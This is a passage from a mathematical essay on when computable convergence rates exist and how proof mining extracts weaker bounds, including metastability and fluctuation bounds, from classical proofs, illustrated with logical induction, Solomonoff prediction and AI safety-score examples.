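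For some theorems, logicians have already worked out whether a computable bound can exist. *Constructive Reverse Mathematics* (Diener, 2020) lists theorems that are equivalent to the principle about sequences of zeros and ones used in the Goldbach proof. They include the convergence of every bounded monotone sequence and the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem, which states that every sequence in a compact set has a convergent subsequence. No algorithm can produce, for every input, what these theorems assert exists.

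A theorem may still have a computable bound even if its proof uses a result that has none. In one pursuit game, a lion chases a man and both move in steps of limited length. The original proof that the lion gets arbitrarily close to the man used repeated, nested compactness arguments. *A uniform betweenness property in metric spaces* (2018) extracts a rate of convergence without using any of these arguments.

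### Arbitrarily slow instances

The third test is whether, for any given time, some system in the class takes longer than that to converge. Suppose an error starts at 1 and shrinks by a factor c at every step. It falls below 0.01 after 44 steps if c = 0.9 and after 4,603 steps if c = 0.999, and the number of steps grows without limit as c approaches 1. A theorem that only requires c to be below 1 therefore has no rate that works for the whole class. The guardrail had the same problem with theories that were almost identical.

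This result is less damaging than the other two because a developer can still get a bound by measuring some property of the system. Slow instances show that the bound must depend on such a property, often the system's distance from a case that the theorem excludes. Here the excluded case is c = 1, and anyone who knows c can calculate that the error is below ε once n exceeds ln(1/ε)/ln(1/c).

Ulrich Krengel showed that convergence in ergodic systems can be arbitrarily slow, a result that Avigad and colleagues describe. For any ergodic system of a standard kind and any sequence that converges to 0, there is a set for which the fraction of time spent in the set approaches its long-run value more slowly than the sequence approaches 0, from almost every starting point. So even for one fixed system, no single rate covers every set. But if we have computable descriptions of the system and the set,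 we can compute a rate for that set.

### Logical induction

*Logical induction*, an example from alignment theory, fails the halting test. It is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Ordinary probability theory cannot do this, because it requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B, and every theorem follows from 1 + 1 = 2. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, an ideal reasoner must be as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2, without doing any calculation. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm that starts out uncertain and improves as it computes.

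"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75 per cent. The market is a computable list of prices for each day. A *deductive process* runs alongside the market and proves more theorems every day. For example, by day n it might have found every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

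A *trader* is a strategy for buying and selling shares that a polynomial-time program can compute. The size of its trades must vary continuously with the prices. Otherwise, the sentence "my price is below 50 cents" would have no stable price, since traders could buy it at any price below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or more. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses stay bounded while its possible gains grow without bound, across all truth assignments consistent with the theorems proved so far. A *logical inductor* is a market that no trader can exploit.

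To construct a logical inductor, Garrabrant and colleagues list all traders, limit how much each can lose, and combine them into a mixture that gives less weight to traders later in the list. Every day the algorithm chooses prices at which the mixture can gain almost nothing, whichever sentences turn out to be true. If any trader could exploit the market, the mixture could too. Since the mixture can't, no trader can.

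The price of every sentence then converges, because if it kept moving between, say, 40 and 50 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limits form a consistent set of probabilities, in which every theorem has probability 1 and every refutable sentence has probability 0. A sentence that has no proof has a limit below 1, a property called *non-dogmatism*.

None of this indicates how long convergence takes. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge "poor convergence bounds" and call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

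### Why no algorithm can bound the wait

Their Proposition 5.5.1 shows that no computable function can bound how long a logical inductor takes to believe a provable sentence. That is, no computable f guarantees, for every provable sentence φ and every ε > 0, that the price of φ is above 1 − ε on every day after day f(φ, ε). This holds for every logical inductor over a theory that can describe computable functions, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers.

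The proof shows that a computable f would let us decide whether any given sentence is provable, which is impossible for such a theory. (If the theory proves only true statements about numbers, this would also solve the halting problem, because "program i halts" would be provable exactly when program i halts.) Given φ, we run two searches in parallel:

1. Look for a proof of φ. If one turns up, answer "provable".
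2. Look for a whole number b and a day n after day f(φ, 1/b) on which the price of φ is at most 1 − 1/b. If they turn up, answer "not provable".

If φ is provable, the search for a proof succeeds. No low price is ever found, because f guarantees a price above 1 − 1/b on every relevant day.

If φ is not provable, the search for a proof never ends. But by non-dogmatism the price converges to a limit below 1, say 0.97. It therefore eventually stays below 0.98, so the other search succeeds at b = 50 or earlier.

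So one search always ends, and its answer is always correct. Since the prices are computable and a computer can check proofs, the false assumption must be that f is computable.

Fixing a single tolerance doesn't make the bound computable. Suppose we could compute, for each provable sentence, a day after which its price stays above 99 cents. For any φ, we compute this day for both φ and its negation, then watch the two prices. Their limits add up to 1, so at least one of the sentences must eventually be priced at 99 cents or less after its day has passed, and that sentence is not provable. This procedure would separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which no algorithm can do for a consistent theory of this kind.

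### What this means for particular sentences

The proposition rules out a single method that works for all sentences. The threshold for a particular provable sentence may still be small.

The proposition also does not imply that a logical inductor learns slowly. If an efficient program generates an infinite list of theorems, the price of the n-th theorem on day n tends to 1, often long before the deductive process could have proved it, though this too is guaranteed only in the limit.

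The difficulty also arises outside markets. A program that lists all proofs will eventually reach a proof of every theorem, but no computable function of a sentence can bound how long that takes. With such a bound, we could check all proofs up to that point and decide whether the sentence is provable.

A bound becomes possible once a proof is available. Suppose the deductive process has proved φ by day m, and consider a trader that buys 2ⁿ(1 − p) shares in φ on each later day n, where p is the price that day. Every share will pay $1, so the trader gains 2ⁿ(1 − p)² dollars and cannot lose. If p were at most 1 − 2^(−n/2) on infinitely many days, the trader would gain at least $1 on each of them and exploit the market. So from some day onwards, the price is within 2^(−n/2) of $1.

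For the algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues construct, we can even calculate the day. If this trader is number k on the list, it has a weight of 2^(−k−1) in the mixture, counting only the copy with a loss limit of $1. The rest of the mixture loses at most $2, and the prices allow the whole mixture to gain at most $1 over all time. The trader's total gain is therefore at most 3 × 2^(k+1) dollars, which keeps the price above 1 − ε from day

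N = max(m, k + 2 log₂(1/ε) + 3)

For a tolerance of 1 per cent, that is at most 17 days after day k or day m, whichever is later. But k can be enormous. If the list orders traders by the length of their programs, a trader with a 100-bit program may come after about 10³⁰ others, which makes the bound useless in practice. The bound is also of little use to someone who already has the proof and so knows that φ is true. Still, the calculation shows that the threshold is computable from φ and the day of its proof. The obstacle to computing it from φ alone is that we cannot compute how long a proof will take to appear, if there is one.

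### Signs that a computable bound exists

Failing to find a counterexample does not prove that a computable bound exists, but some features of a theorem do.

If a computable sequence is monotone and has a computable limit, we can compute its rate of convergence. We compute terms until one is within ε of the limit, and all later terms are at least as close. Avigad and colleagues use this to compute a rate for the theorem about long-run averages from the system, the quantity to be averaged and the norm (size) of the limit. Their proof relies on an increasing sequence whose limit depends on that norm. In an ergodic system, the long-run average converges to the average over the whole space, so the norm is computable. In the system of loops, the norm isn't computable because it depends on which programs halt.

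The sequence does not have to be monotone. *Effective weak convergence and tightness of measures in computable Polish spaces* (2024) shows that it is enough to be able to compute, for any number below the limit, a point after which the terms stay above it, and for any number above the limit, a point after which they stay below it.

Searching gives a computable bound, but a formula requires some knowledge of how fast the terms change. Neri and Powell discuss the sequence that starts at a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly takes the sine. On this range sin x is at most x − x³/8, so 1/x² grows by at least ¼ at each step, and after n steps the value is at most 2/√n. For a tolerance of 0.01, this gives a bound of 40,000 steps, while the sequence starting from 1 needs about 30,000.

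Another good sign is that the theorem has the form "for all, there exists" and a computer can check its conclusion, as with the theorem about primes. Convergence also takes this form when the error never increases, because the final "for all later times" then adds nothing. *Quantitative asymptotic regularity results for the composition of two mappings* (2015) uses this for the distance between successive steps of an iterative method. That distance never grows, so any bound on when it first falls below the tolerance is a rate of convergence.

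A search still has to be rerun for every system. A single bound for a whole class of systems usually requires limits on the parameters, such as the size of the space. *An application of proof mining to nonlinear iterations* (2012) gives a rate that depends on the space only through a bound on distances and a measure of how strongly curved the space's balls are. The rate does not otherwise depend on the starting point or the function being iterated.

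When a problem asks for a solution, such as the point where a function is largest, uniqueness can make the solution computable. Daniel Lacombe and Specker each constructed a computable function on the interval from 0 to 1 that reaches its maximum only at points that no algorithm can compute. If the maximum of a computable function occurs at a single point, an algorithm can compute that point by cutting the interval into ever smaller pieces and discarding those where the function is certainly below its maximum, until all that remain fit inside an interval of length ε.

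A quantitative form of uniqueness also shows how accurate the search must be. It is a function that gives, for each ε, a δ such that any two points whose values are within δ of the best are within ε of each other. When minimising (x − c)², we can take δ = ε²/4, which is 0.000025 for ε = 0.01. For the flatter function (x − c)⁴, we can take δ = ε⁴/16, which is about 40,000 times smaller for the same ε. Diener notes that assuming there is at most one solution often makes an existence theorem fully constructive. Logicians can also extract such a function from suitable proofs of ordinary uniqueness, as Kohlenbach did for the problem of approximating functions by polynomials.

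Finally, a rate for a theorem's assumptions can sometimes be turned into a rate for its conclusion. The first Borel–Cantelli lemma states that if the probabilities of a sequence of events have a finite sum, then almost surely only finitely many of the events happen. Arthan and Oliva (2020) show in *On the Borel-Cantelli Lemmas, the Erdős-Rényi Theorem, and the Kochen-Stone Theorem* that the rate at which the sum converges carries over unchanged to the conclusion. For instance, if an AI system's n-th action causes harm with probability at most 1/n², the probabilities of harm for all actions after the hundredth add up to less than 1/100, so with probability above 99 per cent none of those actions causes harm.

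If a theorem fails the halting test, the missing input may be a rate of convergence for something the theorem assumes converges. Kronecker's lemma, a standard tool for proving that averages converge, assumes that a certain infinite sum converges. *A finitary Kronecker's lemma and large deviations in the Strong Law* (2024) shows that any general rate for the lemma's conclusion must depend on a rate for that sum.

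But an extra rate is not always enough. If the probabilities of a sequence of events add up to infinity, the Kochen–Stone theorem gives a lower bound on the probability that infinitely many of the events happen, even if they depend on each other. Arthan and Oliva construct events with computable probabilities for which the theorem has no computable rate of convergence. They could, however, compute a rate of metastability from how fast the sum of the probabilities grows.

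## Choosing a weaker bound when no rate exists

When no algorithm can compute a rate of convergence, one can look for a weaker bound instead. Avigad (2016), in *Computability and uniformity in ergodic theory*, introduces the options with an infinite sequence of zeros and ones that contains only finitely many ones. There are three equivalent ways to state this, and each leaves out a different number:

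- There are no ones after some position n. The missing number is a position.
- There are at most k ones, for some k. The missing number is a count.
- There are not infinitely many ones. So if a rule names a later position for every position and predicts a one there, some prediction must be wrong. The missing number is a bound on how soon that happens.

A rate of convergence gives a time after which the sequence never moves by more than ε. A *fluctuation bound* limits how many such movements occur but not when. A *rate of metastability* limits the wait for the first stretch of a requested length without such a movement. In *Fluctuations, effective learnability and metastability in analysis*, Kohlenbach and Safarik (2013) place between the last two in strength a *learnable rate*, which is a guess at the threshold that needs only a bounded number of corrections.

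### A safety score that never falls

Suppose a developer records the best score an AI system has achieved so far on a safety test scored from 0 to 1. This best score never falls, so it converges. The developer wants to know when it has levelled off to within ε = 0.1, but no algorithm can compute that time from the scores.

The number of rises has a limit, as with the rising sequence discussed earlier. Here it is nine, because ten separate rises of more than 0.1 would add up to more than 1. (The earlier limit was ten because it also counted rises of exactly 0.1.)

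This count also gives a rate of metastability. Let g be a function with g(n) > n, and suppose a stable stretch that starts at step n must last until step g(n). The window from n to g(n) is stable if the score rises by at most 0.1 between those two steps. Then a stable window starts no later than step g⁹(0), where g⁹(0) is the result of applying g nine times, starting from 0.

To prove this, take the ten windows

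0 to g(0), g(0) to g²(0), …, g⁹(0) to g¹⁰(0)

Each of the ten intervals begins where the previous one ends, and the last starts at g⁹(0). If the score rose by more than 0.1 in every interval, it would rise by more than 1 in total, which is impossible. So at least one interval is stable, and it starts no later than g⁹(0).

| g(n) | Where the ten windows start | A stable window starts by |
|---|---|---|
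| n + 100 | 0, 100, 200, …, 900 | step 900 |
| 2n + 1 | 0, 1, 3, 7, 15, 31, 63, 127, 255, 511 | step 511 |
| 2ⁿ | 0, 1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536, 2^65,536, … | a step far beyond 2^65,536 |

The function n + 100 gives a window of 100 steps, and 2n + 1 gives one slightly longer than all the time before it. With 2ⁿ, the sixth iterate is already 2^65,536, a number with 19,729 digits, and three more iterations remain, so the bound is explicit but vacuous.

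No better bound holds for every such score. If the score starts at 0 and jumps by 1/9 at steps 100, 200, …, 900, then every 100-step window that starts before step 900 contains a jump. Jumps at g(0), g²(0), …, g⁹(0) give the same result for any g that never decreases.

Published versions of this bound differ slightly. *On quantitative convergence for stochastic processes* (Neri and Powell, 2024) requires the change to be strictly less than ε, and so uses the tenth iterate. *Metastable convergence theorems* (Avigad and colleagues) uses the eleventh. For 100-step windows, these versions add 100 and 200 steps, respectively.

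The bound depends only on ε and g, so it is the same for every score of this kind. No single rate of convergence can hold for all such scores, because a score may make its last jump arbitrarily late.

A sequence that has a stable window for every ε and every g must converge. If it didn't, then for some ε, a movement of more than ε would follow every step n. We could choose g(n) late enough to include that movement, so no window from n to g(n) would be stable. This argument doesn't let us compute a threshold, because finding the right g may require knowing when all the future movements happen.

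### What an operator gets from each bound

With a rate of convergence, an operator knows a step after which the score can't rise by more than 0.1. One more evaluation at that step will stay accurate to within 0.1, so the operator can then stop checking.

A fluctuation bound lets the operator plan for repeated evaluations. An operator who evaluates the system again whenever the score has risen by more than 0.1 since the last evaluation will do so at most nine times. But the repeats could all happen in the first hour, or the ninth could come after ten years.

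A rate of metastability helps when a task needs a period of little change. Suppose an audit takes 100 steps, and its result is useful only if the score rises by at most 0.1 during the audit. If the operator runs ten audits back to back from step 0, the score will rise by at most 0.1 during at least one of them. The operator can identify such an audit only after it ends, by comparing the scores at its start and end.

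The operator cannot tell that a stable window is permanent unless the score is already near its maximum. A score that has stayed at 0.4 for a trillion steps may still jump to 0.8, but a score of 0.93 can rise by at most 0.07, so it has permanently levelled off.

The bounds for a safety score also apply to the worst failure rate found so far, because it too never falls and lies between 0 and 1. A late jump in this rate is bad news, though, whereas a late jump in a safety score is good news.

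### Guesses with a limited number of corrections

A learnable rate consists of a rule L and a number B. The learner first guesses that the threshold is 0. Whenever a movement of more than ε occurs after the guessed threshold, the learner applies L to the time of that movement to get a new guess. This happens at most B times.

For the safety score, the learner can change its guess to the current step whenever the score has risen by more than 0.1 since the guessed threshold. Each correction requires a further rise of more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, so there are at most nine. The last guess is correct, but the learner can't know that it is the last unless the score at that step is at least 0.9, which is always the case after nine corrections.

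The same rule turns any fluctuation bound into a learnable rate, because each correction corresponds to a separate fluctuation. A learnable rate also gives a rate of metastability. Suppose L and g never decrease. If the window from 0 to g(0) contains a movement of more than ε, the next guess is at most L(g(0)). If the window starting at that guess also contains such a movement, the guess after that is at most L(g(L(g(0)))), and so on. The learner makes at most B corrections, so a stable window starts no later than the value reached by starting from 0 and applying g and then L, B times. For the score, L leaves its input unchanged and B is 9, which gives g⁹(0) again.

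Kohlenbach and Safarik show that the converse also holds for convergence statements. If a rate of metastability has this form, with L and B independent of g, then the rate of convergence is learnable. One can therefore often tell from the formula that it contains more information than a typical rate of metastability. (Neri and Powell use "learnable" more narrowly, for rates that only iterate g, and show that such a rate is equivalent to a fluctuation bound.)

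### Why the order cannot be reversed

A rate of convergence gives a fluctuation bound, because every fluctuation must start before the threshold N, which leaves room for at most N separate ones. So each kind of bound gives all the weaker ones. Kohlenbach and Safarik prove that no algorithm can reverse any of these steps. Specker sequences, which increase but have no computable rate, already separate fluctuation bounds from rates of convergence. The other two separations need new examples, which also use the halting problem.

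A sequence can have a learnable rate but no computable fluctuation bound. In one such sequence, each program that halts causes a burst of movement: if program k halts after n steps, the sequence swings about n times between 0 and 2⁻ᵏ. A computable bound on the number of swings of this size would limit how long program k can run before halting, which would solve the halting problem. The rate is still learnable because the learner can work out k and n from one swing, calculate when the burst will end, and move its guess past that point. Only programs numbered up to k can cause swings of at least 2⁻ᵏ, so the learner makes at most one correction for each of these programs.

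The other example nests this idea. When one search succeeds, the time it took determines how many further searches can disturb the sequence. As a result, no computable function bounds the number of corrections, but the sequence still has a computable rate of metastability. The formula for this rate nests one iteration of g inside another.

The reasoning in a proof indicates which bound to expect. If the proof relies on case splits of the form "this search succeeds or it never does", and we can bound the number of searches in advance, Kohlenbach and Safarik can extract a learnable rate. For the safety score, nine searches are enough, one for each of the marks 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9. Each search succeeds if the score ever exceeds its mark. The learner starts from the assumption that no search will succeed and makes a correction when one does. After the last success, the score stays between two neighbouring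 marks, which are 0.1 apart. Proofs that use classical logic without this restriction still give a rate of metastability in a large class of cases.

Kohlenbach and Safarik give no similar way to tell in advance from the proof whether it yields a fluctuation bound. They first extract L and B, then compare how far L moves the guess with the time between fluctuations. Suppose fluctuations around step n are always at least n/10 steps apart, and L moves the guess ahead by at most n steps. Each move then skips at most about ten fluctuations, and their formula gives a total bound of 12B. This check fails in the burst example, because one move can skip an arbitrarily long burst. It also fails for the data extracted from proofs about Halpern iterations, which extend long-run averages to nonlinear maps. The rate there is learnable, but these data don't give a fluctuation bound, though a different proof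 might.

Model theory gives another reason to expect a rate of metastability when stronger bounds are missing. In *Model theory and metric convergence I*, Dueñez and Iovino (2016) prove that metastability with a given rate is essentially the only form of convergence that continuous first-order logic, a logic for spaces with a notion of distance, can express. As a result, if a sequence converges in every structure that satisfies a set of axioms in this logic, one rate of metastability works for all of those structures. The proof uses compactness, so it shows that the shared rate exists without giving a formula for it.

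### Long-run averages

For the theorem about long-run averages, no algorithm can compute a rate of convergence from the system alone, as the example with points moving round loops showed. Avigad and colleagues therefore derive a rate of metastability in *Local stability of ergodic averages*. It depends only on g and on the size (norm) of the averaged quantity divided by ε, so the same bound holds for all systems.

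In the loop example, the quantity is 1 when a point is in the left half of its loop and 0 otherwise. Its norm is √½, or about 0.71. For ε = 0.1 and windows of 100 steps, the formula applies a function 32,768 times, and each application multiplies the result by more than 10¹¹, so the final bound has about 370,000 digits.

A fluctuation bound does far better here. Limiting the total movement gives such a bound for the safety score, but not for averages, because their total movement can be infinite. For example, if a quantity alternates between 1 and −1, its averages are 1, 0, 1/3, 0, 1/5, 0 and so on. Their total movement is infinite, although only nine of the movements are larger than 0.1.

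The squares of the movements do have a finite sum. Avigad describes a theorem of Jones, Ostrovskii and Rosenblatt, by which this sum is at most (25‖f‖)², where ‖f‖ is the norm of the averaged quantity. Every movement of at least ε adds at least ε² to the sum, so there are at most (25‖f‖/ε)² of them. In the loop example this allows 31,250. By the same argument as for the safety score, a stable window of 100 steps then starts by about step 3.1 million. (Stability here means that the root-mean-square change over all starting points is below 0.1. The average for one particular point may still change by more.)

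Avigad, Gerhardy and Towsner derived their bound in 2007 without knowing about this theorem. So a fluctuation bound is worth looking for first, even when one needs only a stable window, because it can give a much smaller rate of metastability.

### Solomonoff prediction

A guarantee about an idealised learner also limits a sum of squares. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed *Solomonoff prediction*, a method for predicting the next bit of a sequence from the previous ones. It considers every process that a computer program can describe. Each process gives a probability for the next bit after any sequence of earlier bits. A process μ starts with weight 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the length in bits of its shortest description. The method updates these weights by Bayes' rule and predicts with the weighted average of the processes' probabilities. No computer can run it exactly, but alignment theorists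 often use it as a model of an ideal learner.

Let μₜ be the true probability that bit t is 1, given the earlier bits, and let Mₜ be the predicted probability. If μ is the true process, then

Σ E[(Mₜ − μₜ)²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ)

where the sum runs over all time and E denotes the expected value under μ. The proof is short:

1. The average includes μ with weight 2^(−K(μ)). So the predictor gives every possible sequence at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability that μ gives it.
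2. The logarithm of the true probability of the data divided by the predicted probability is therefore at most K(μ) · ln 2, however long the sequence.
3. The expected value of this logarithm is the sum of the expected Kullback–Leibler divergences between the true and predicted probabilities at each step.
4. For a prediction about one bit, Pinsker's inequality states that this divergence is at least 2(Mₜ − μₜ)². Dividing by 2 gives the bound.

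If the shortest description of the true process μ has length K(μ) = 1,000 bits, the expected total squared error is at most about 347. Each error larger than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of such errors is at most about 35,000. Someone who doesn't know K(μ) can use the length of any description of μ, which gives a larger but still correct bound.

The sum covers all of time, so the bound doesn't show when the errors happen. The predictor could make most of them in the first million steps, or make one after a trillion accurate predictions.

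No refinement of the proof can give a time that is computable from description length alone. Consider a process that outputs 0s until a certain program halts and 1s from then on. Its description is only slightly longer than the program. The predictor gives an endless sequence of 0s some positive probability w. The first 1 can arrive at only one step, so the probabilities the predictor assigns in advance to its arriving at each step add up to at most 1. After seeing only 0s, the predictor can therefore give a probability of ½ or more to the next symbol being 1 at no more than 2/w steps. If the program halts at any other step, the predictor's error at that step is larger than ½.

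No algorithm can take a length k and output a time after which errors above 0.1 stop for every deterministic process with a description of at most k bits. Such a time exists for each k, since there are finitely many of these processes and each causes finitely many such errors. But if we could compute it, we would know how long to wait for any program to halt, apart from a finite list of exceptional steps, and could then solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

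We can still get an accurate stretch of any fixed length. We divide time into windows of a million steps. If each of the first 3.5 million windows had at least a 1 per cent chance of containing an error above 0.1, the expected number of such errors would be at least 35,000, slightly more than the bound allows. So at least one of these windows has less than a 1 per cent chance of containing such an error, and all of them end by step 3.5 × 10¹². Neri and Powell prove a general theorem of this kind for any disturbance whose expected number of occurrences has a known bound. The theorem doesn't identify the window or guarantee anything about the windows that follow.

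The same proof works for a finite list of theories, such as the guardrail's. If the true theory has prior p₀ and the system predicts yes-or-no outcomes with the weighted average of all the theories, the expected total squared error is at most ½ ln(1/p₀). For 1,024 equally probable theories this is about 3.5, so the expected number of errors above 0.1 is less than 350. Unlike the guardrail's threshold, this bound doesn't require independent data or a limit on how similar the theories are. When two theories overlap by 1 − 10⁻⁹, the threshold formula gives about 12 billion observations, while the error bound stays the same.

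The error bound doesn't need to depend on how similar the rival theories are, because confusing near-identical theories rarely affects a prediction. Suppose two equally probable theories differ only about a situation that comes up once in a billion observations. In that situation, one gives harm a probability of 1 and the other gives it a probability of 0. The average of the two predicts harm with probability ½ the first time the situation comes up, and is exactly right from then on. Its only error has a square of 0.25, which is within the limit of ½ ln 2, or about 0.35. That error comes after a billion observations on average, in the one situation where a correct prediction could have prevented the harm.

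## Extracting a bound from a proof

A short counting argument gave the rate of metastability for the safety score. For longer proofs, where nobody can see in advance what to count, logicians have a general procedure that works through the proof step by step. The procedure is easiest to follow on a theorem with a very short proof.

### The version with the fewest failures

Suppose a developer releases an endless series of versions of an AI system, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and tests each one. Let f(n) be the number of tests that version n fails. Then some version has the fewest failures:

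∃n ∀m: f(n) ≤ f(m)

The proof starts with version 0. If no version has fewer failures, version 0 is a best version. Otherwise, we move to a version with fewer failures and repeat the check. Every move removes at least one failure, so there are at most f(0) moves, and the last version reached is a best one. *Interactive Learning Based Realizability and 1-Backtracking Games* (2011) presents this argument as an induction in which an "oracle" supplies each better version, because the proof gives no way to compute it.

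No algorithm can find a best version for every computable f. Given any program, let f(n) be 0 if the program halts within n steps and 1 otherwise. If an algorithm could always find a best version n, we could solve the halting problem by computing f(n), which would be 0 if the program halts and 1 if it never does. No algorithm can always compute a bound B such that some best version is at most B, either. If one could, we could run the program for B steps, and if it had not halted by then, it never would.

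### The challenge version

Now suppose that a critic has a rule g, which names a rival version g(n) for every version n. The developer only has to find a version that does at least as well as its own rival:

∀g ∃n: f(n) ≤ f(g(n))

The *challenge version* of the theorem has the form "for all, there exists", and the developer can check any proposed n with a single comparison.

The developer can start with version 0 and move to the rival whenever the rival has fewer failures. The candidates are therefore 0, g(0), g(g(0)) and so on. Since every move removes at least one failure, one of the first f(0) + 1 candidates must work.

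For example, let f(0) = 3 and g(n) = n + 10. The candidates are versions 0, 10, 20 and 30. If versions 0, 10 and 20 each have more failures than the next candidate, then version 10 has at most two failures, version 20 at most one, and version 30 none. Version 40 can't have fewer than zero failures, so version 30 works. The bound of 30 depends only on f(0) and g, so the developer can calculate it before testing any later version.

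In *Existential witness extraction in classical realizability and via a negative translation*, Miquel (2011) ran a program based on this proof, with f(x) = |x − 1000| and g(x) = 2x + 1. It tried 0, 1, 3, 7, 15, 31, 63, 127, 255 and 511, and stopped at x = 1023, where f(x) is 23 and f(g(x)) is 1,047. This took 11 tries, although the bound allows 1,001. The program never tried 1000, where f has its minimum, because applying g repeatedly from 0 never produces 1000.

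The challenge version for a single g is thus much weaker than the original theorem, but the challenge version for every g is equivalent to it. If there were no best version, the critic could let g(n) be the first version better than n, and no n would satisfy the challenge. *A note on the finitization of Abelian and Tauberian theorems* (Powell, 2019) proves the same equivalence for a general class of statements that includes convergence, whose challenge version is called metastability.

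### Finding the steps that lose the number

We found this challenge version and its bound by inspection. The general method derives both from the proof, starting with a list of the proof's lemmas and their logical forms.

Some lemmas only assert an equation or inequality for all inputs, such as sin x ≤ x − x³/8 for x between 0 and 1. They contain no unknown number to extract, so they need only be true, and we can ignore their proofs. Kohlenbach and Oliva show in *Proof mining* that we can also ignore the proofs of some non-constructive principles. One is that every continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 reaches its lowest value at some point. Such a point may not be computable, but for any n an algorithm can find a point where the value is within 2⁻ⁿ of the lowest, which is all the extracted bound needs.

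The steps that need work are those that assert something exists without showing how to find it. The proof about versions has one such step, the claim that either some version has fewer failures than n or none does. This is an instance of *excluded middle*, the classical principle that every statement is either true or false, as is the case split in the Goldbach proof.

### The negative translation

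The *negative translation* turns a classical proof into a constructive one by weakening what it proves. In constructive mathematics, "not not A" is weaker than A, because it means only that A cannot be refuted. A version due to Sigekatu Kuroda, which Neri, Oliva and Pischke (2026), in *A systematic way of analysing proofs in probability theory*, use, puts "not not" (¬¬) in front of the whole statement and after every "for all". For the best version, this gives

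¬¬∃n ∀m ¬¬(f(n) ≤ f(m))

We can drop the inner ¬¬ because a computer can compare two numbers. This leaves ¬¬∃n ∀m: f(n) ≤ f(m), or "it is impossible that there is no best version".

This weaker statement has a constructive proof, which never requires us to decide whether a better version exists. Suppose there is no best version. A version with no failures would be best, so every version has at least one. A version with exactly one failure would then be best, so every version has at least two. Repeating this step shows that every version has more than f(0) failures, which is false for version 0.

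The translation likewise changes the convergence statement "for every ε there is a threshold N" to "for every ε, it is impossible that there is no threshold N".

### The functional interpretation

The *functional interpretation* gets a method out of this weaker statement. It rewrites every statement in the form

∃x ∀y: A(x, y)

where A contains no quantifiers, and x and y can be numbers or functions. We can think of x as a proposed solution and y as a challenge to it. Two of Gödel's rules do most of the work:

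- "For all z there is an x such that for all y, A(z, x, y)" becomes ∃X ∀z ∀y: A(z, X(z), y). The function X gives a solution for each z.
- "If ∃x ∀y: A(x, y), then ∃u ∀v: B(u, v)" becomes ∃U ∃Y ∀x ∀v: A(x, Y(x, v)) → B(U(x), v). The function U turns a solution x of A into a solution of B, and Y turns a challenge v to that new solution into a challenge to x.

Gödel's interpretation treats "not A" as "A implies 0 = 1". Nothing can solve 0 = 1, so the rule for implications leaves only the function that produces challenges:

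∃Y ∀x: ¬A(x, Y(x))

In words, some rule Y refutes every proposed solution. Negating once more gives

∃X ∀Y: A(X(Y), Y(X(Y)))

so there is a method X that takes any such rule Y and finds a solution that Y fails to refute. If A is the comparison f(n) ≤ f(m) and we write g for Y, this becomes

∃X ∀g: f(X(g)) ≤ f(g(X(g)))

which is the challenge version, together with a function X that finds the n.

The constructive proof supplies X. Gödel showed how to attach a function to every axiom and how to combine these functions at every step of reasoning, so that induction turns into recursion. The proof about versions went up from zero failures to f(0), one failure at a time. The corresponding functions are

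X₀(n) = n

Xₖ₊₁(n) = n if f(n) ≤ f(g(n)), and Xₖ(g(n)) otherwise

where Xₖ handles any version n with at most k failures. Starting at version 0 with k = f(0), they carry out the developer's search.

The double negation makes N depend on g as well as ε, so a classical proof of convergence usually gives only a rate of metastability. A constructive proof doesn't need the negative translation, so its N depends only on ε. The double negation doesn't weaken the bound for a theorem of the form "for all x there is a y" whose conclusion a computer can check, because the interpretation turns ¬¬∃y back into ∃y.

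### Bounds instead of exact values

The function X finds an exact n by testing f at several versions. A bound is easier to get. For example, nobody knows whether the Goldbach sequence converges to 0 or 1, but its limit is obviously at most 1.

The *monotone functional interpretation* looks for bounds from the start. It uses *majorants*, which are upper bounds that also work for functions. A number majorizes every number that is no larger. A function g* majorizes g if g* never decreases and g*(n) ≥ g(n) for every n. Every function on the whole numbers has such a majorant, for example

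g⁺(n) = the largest of g(0), g(1), …, g(n)

A majorant of a function that takes other functions as inputs must turn majorants of the inputs into a majorant of the output.

In the extracted functions, Xₖ₊₁(n) is either n or Xₖ(g(n)), depending on a test of f. The monotone version uses the larger of the two and skips the test. So for every f with f(0) ≤ K there is an

n ≤ (g⁺)ᴷ(0) such that f(n) ≤ f(g(n))

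where (g⁺)ᴷ(0) is the result of applying g⁺ K times, starting from 0. With K = 3 and g(n) = n + 10, this gives 30 for every series of versions that starts with at most three failures. The table shows how the theorem changed along the way.

| Stage | Statement |
|---|---|
| Original theorem | ∃n ∀m: f(n) ≤ f(m) |
| Negative translation | ¬¬∃n ∀m: f(n) ≤ f(m) |
| Functional interpretation | ∃X ∀g: f(X(g)) ≤ f(g(X(g))) |
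| Monotone variant | for all g and K, if f(0) ≤ K, then some n ≤ (g⁺)ᴷ(0) has f(n) ≤ f(g(n)) |

The search for exact values can succeed even when a bound needs more information. Suppose the developer ranks versions by severe failures first and counts minor failures only to break ties. The search still ends, as *Sequential algorithms and the computational content of classical proofs* (2018) proves for any ranking without infinite descents. But the failure counts for version 0 no longer limit the number of tries. If version 0 has one severe failure and no minor ones, a rival with no severe failures and a million minor ones ranks higher, and the search may then make a million more moves.

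To get a bound, we need a majorant for the number of minor failures. Suppose version n has at most n of them, and g(n) = n + 10 as before. If version 0 loses to version 10, then version 10 has no severe failures and at most ten minor ones. At most ten more moves can follow, so some version up to 110 works.

### What the extraction theorems guarantee

General extraction theorems state in advance which proofs must yield a computable bound. One of the basic ones, in Kohlenbach and Oliva's survey, covers theorems of the form

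for all x and all y in a compact space, there is a whole number z such that B(x, y, z)

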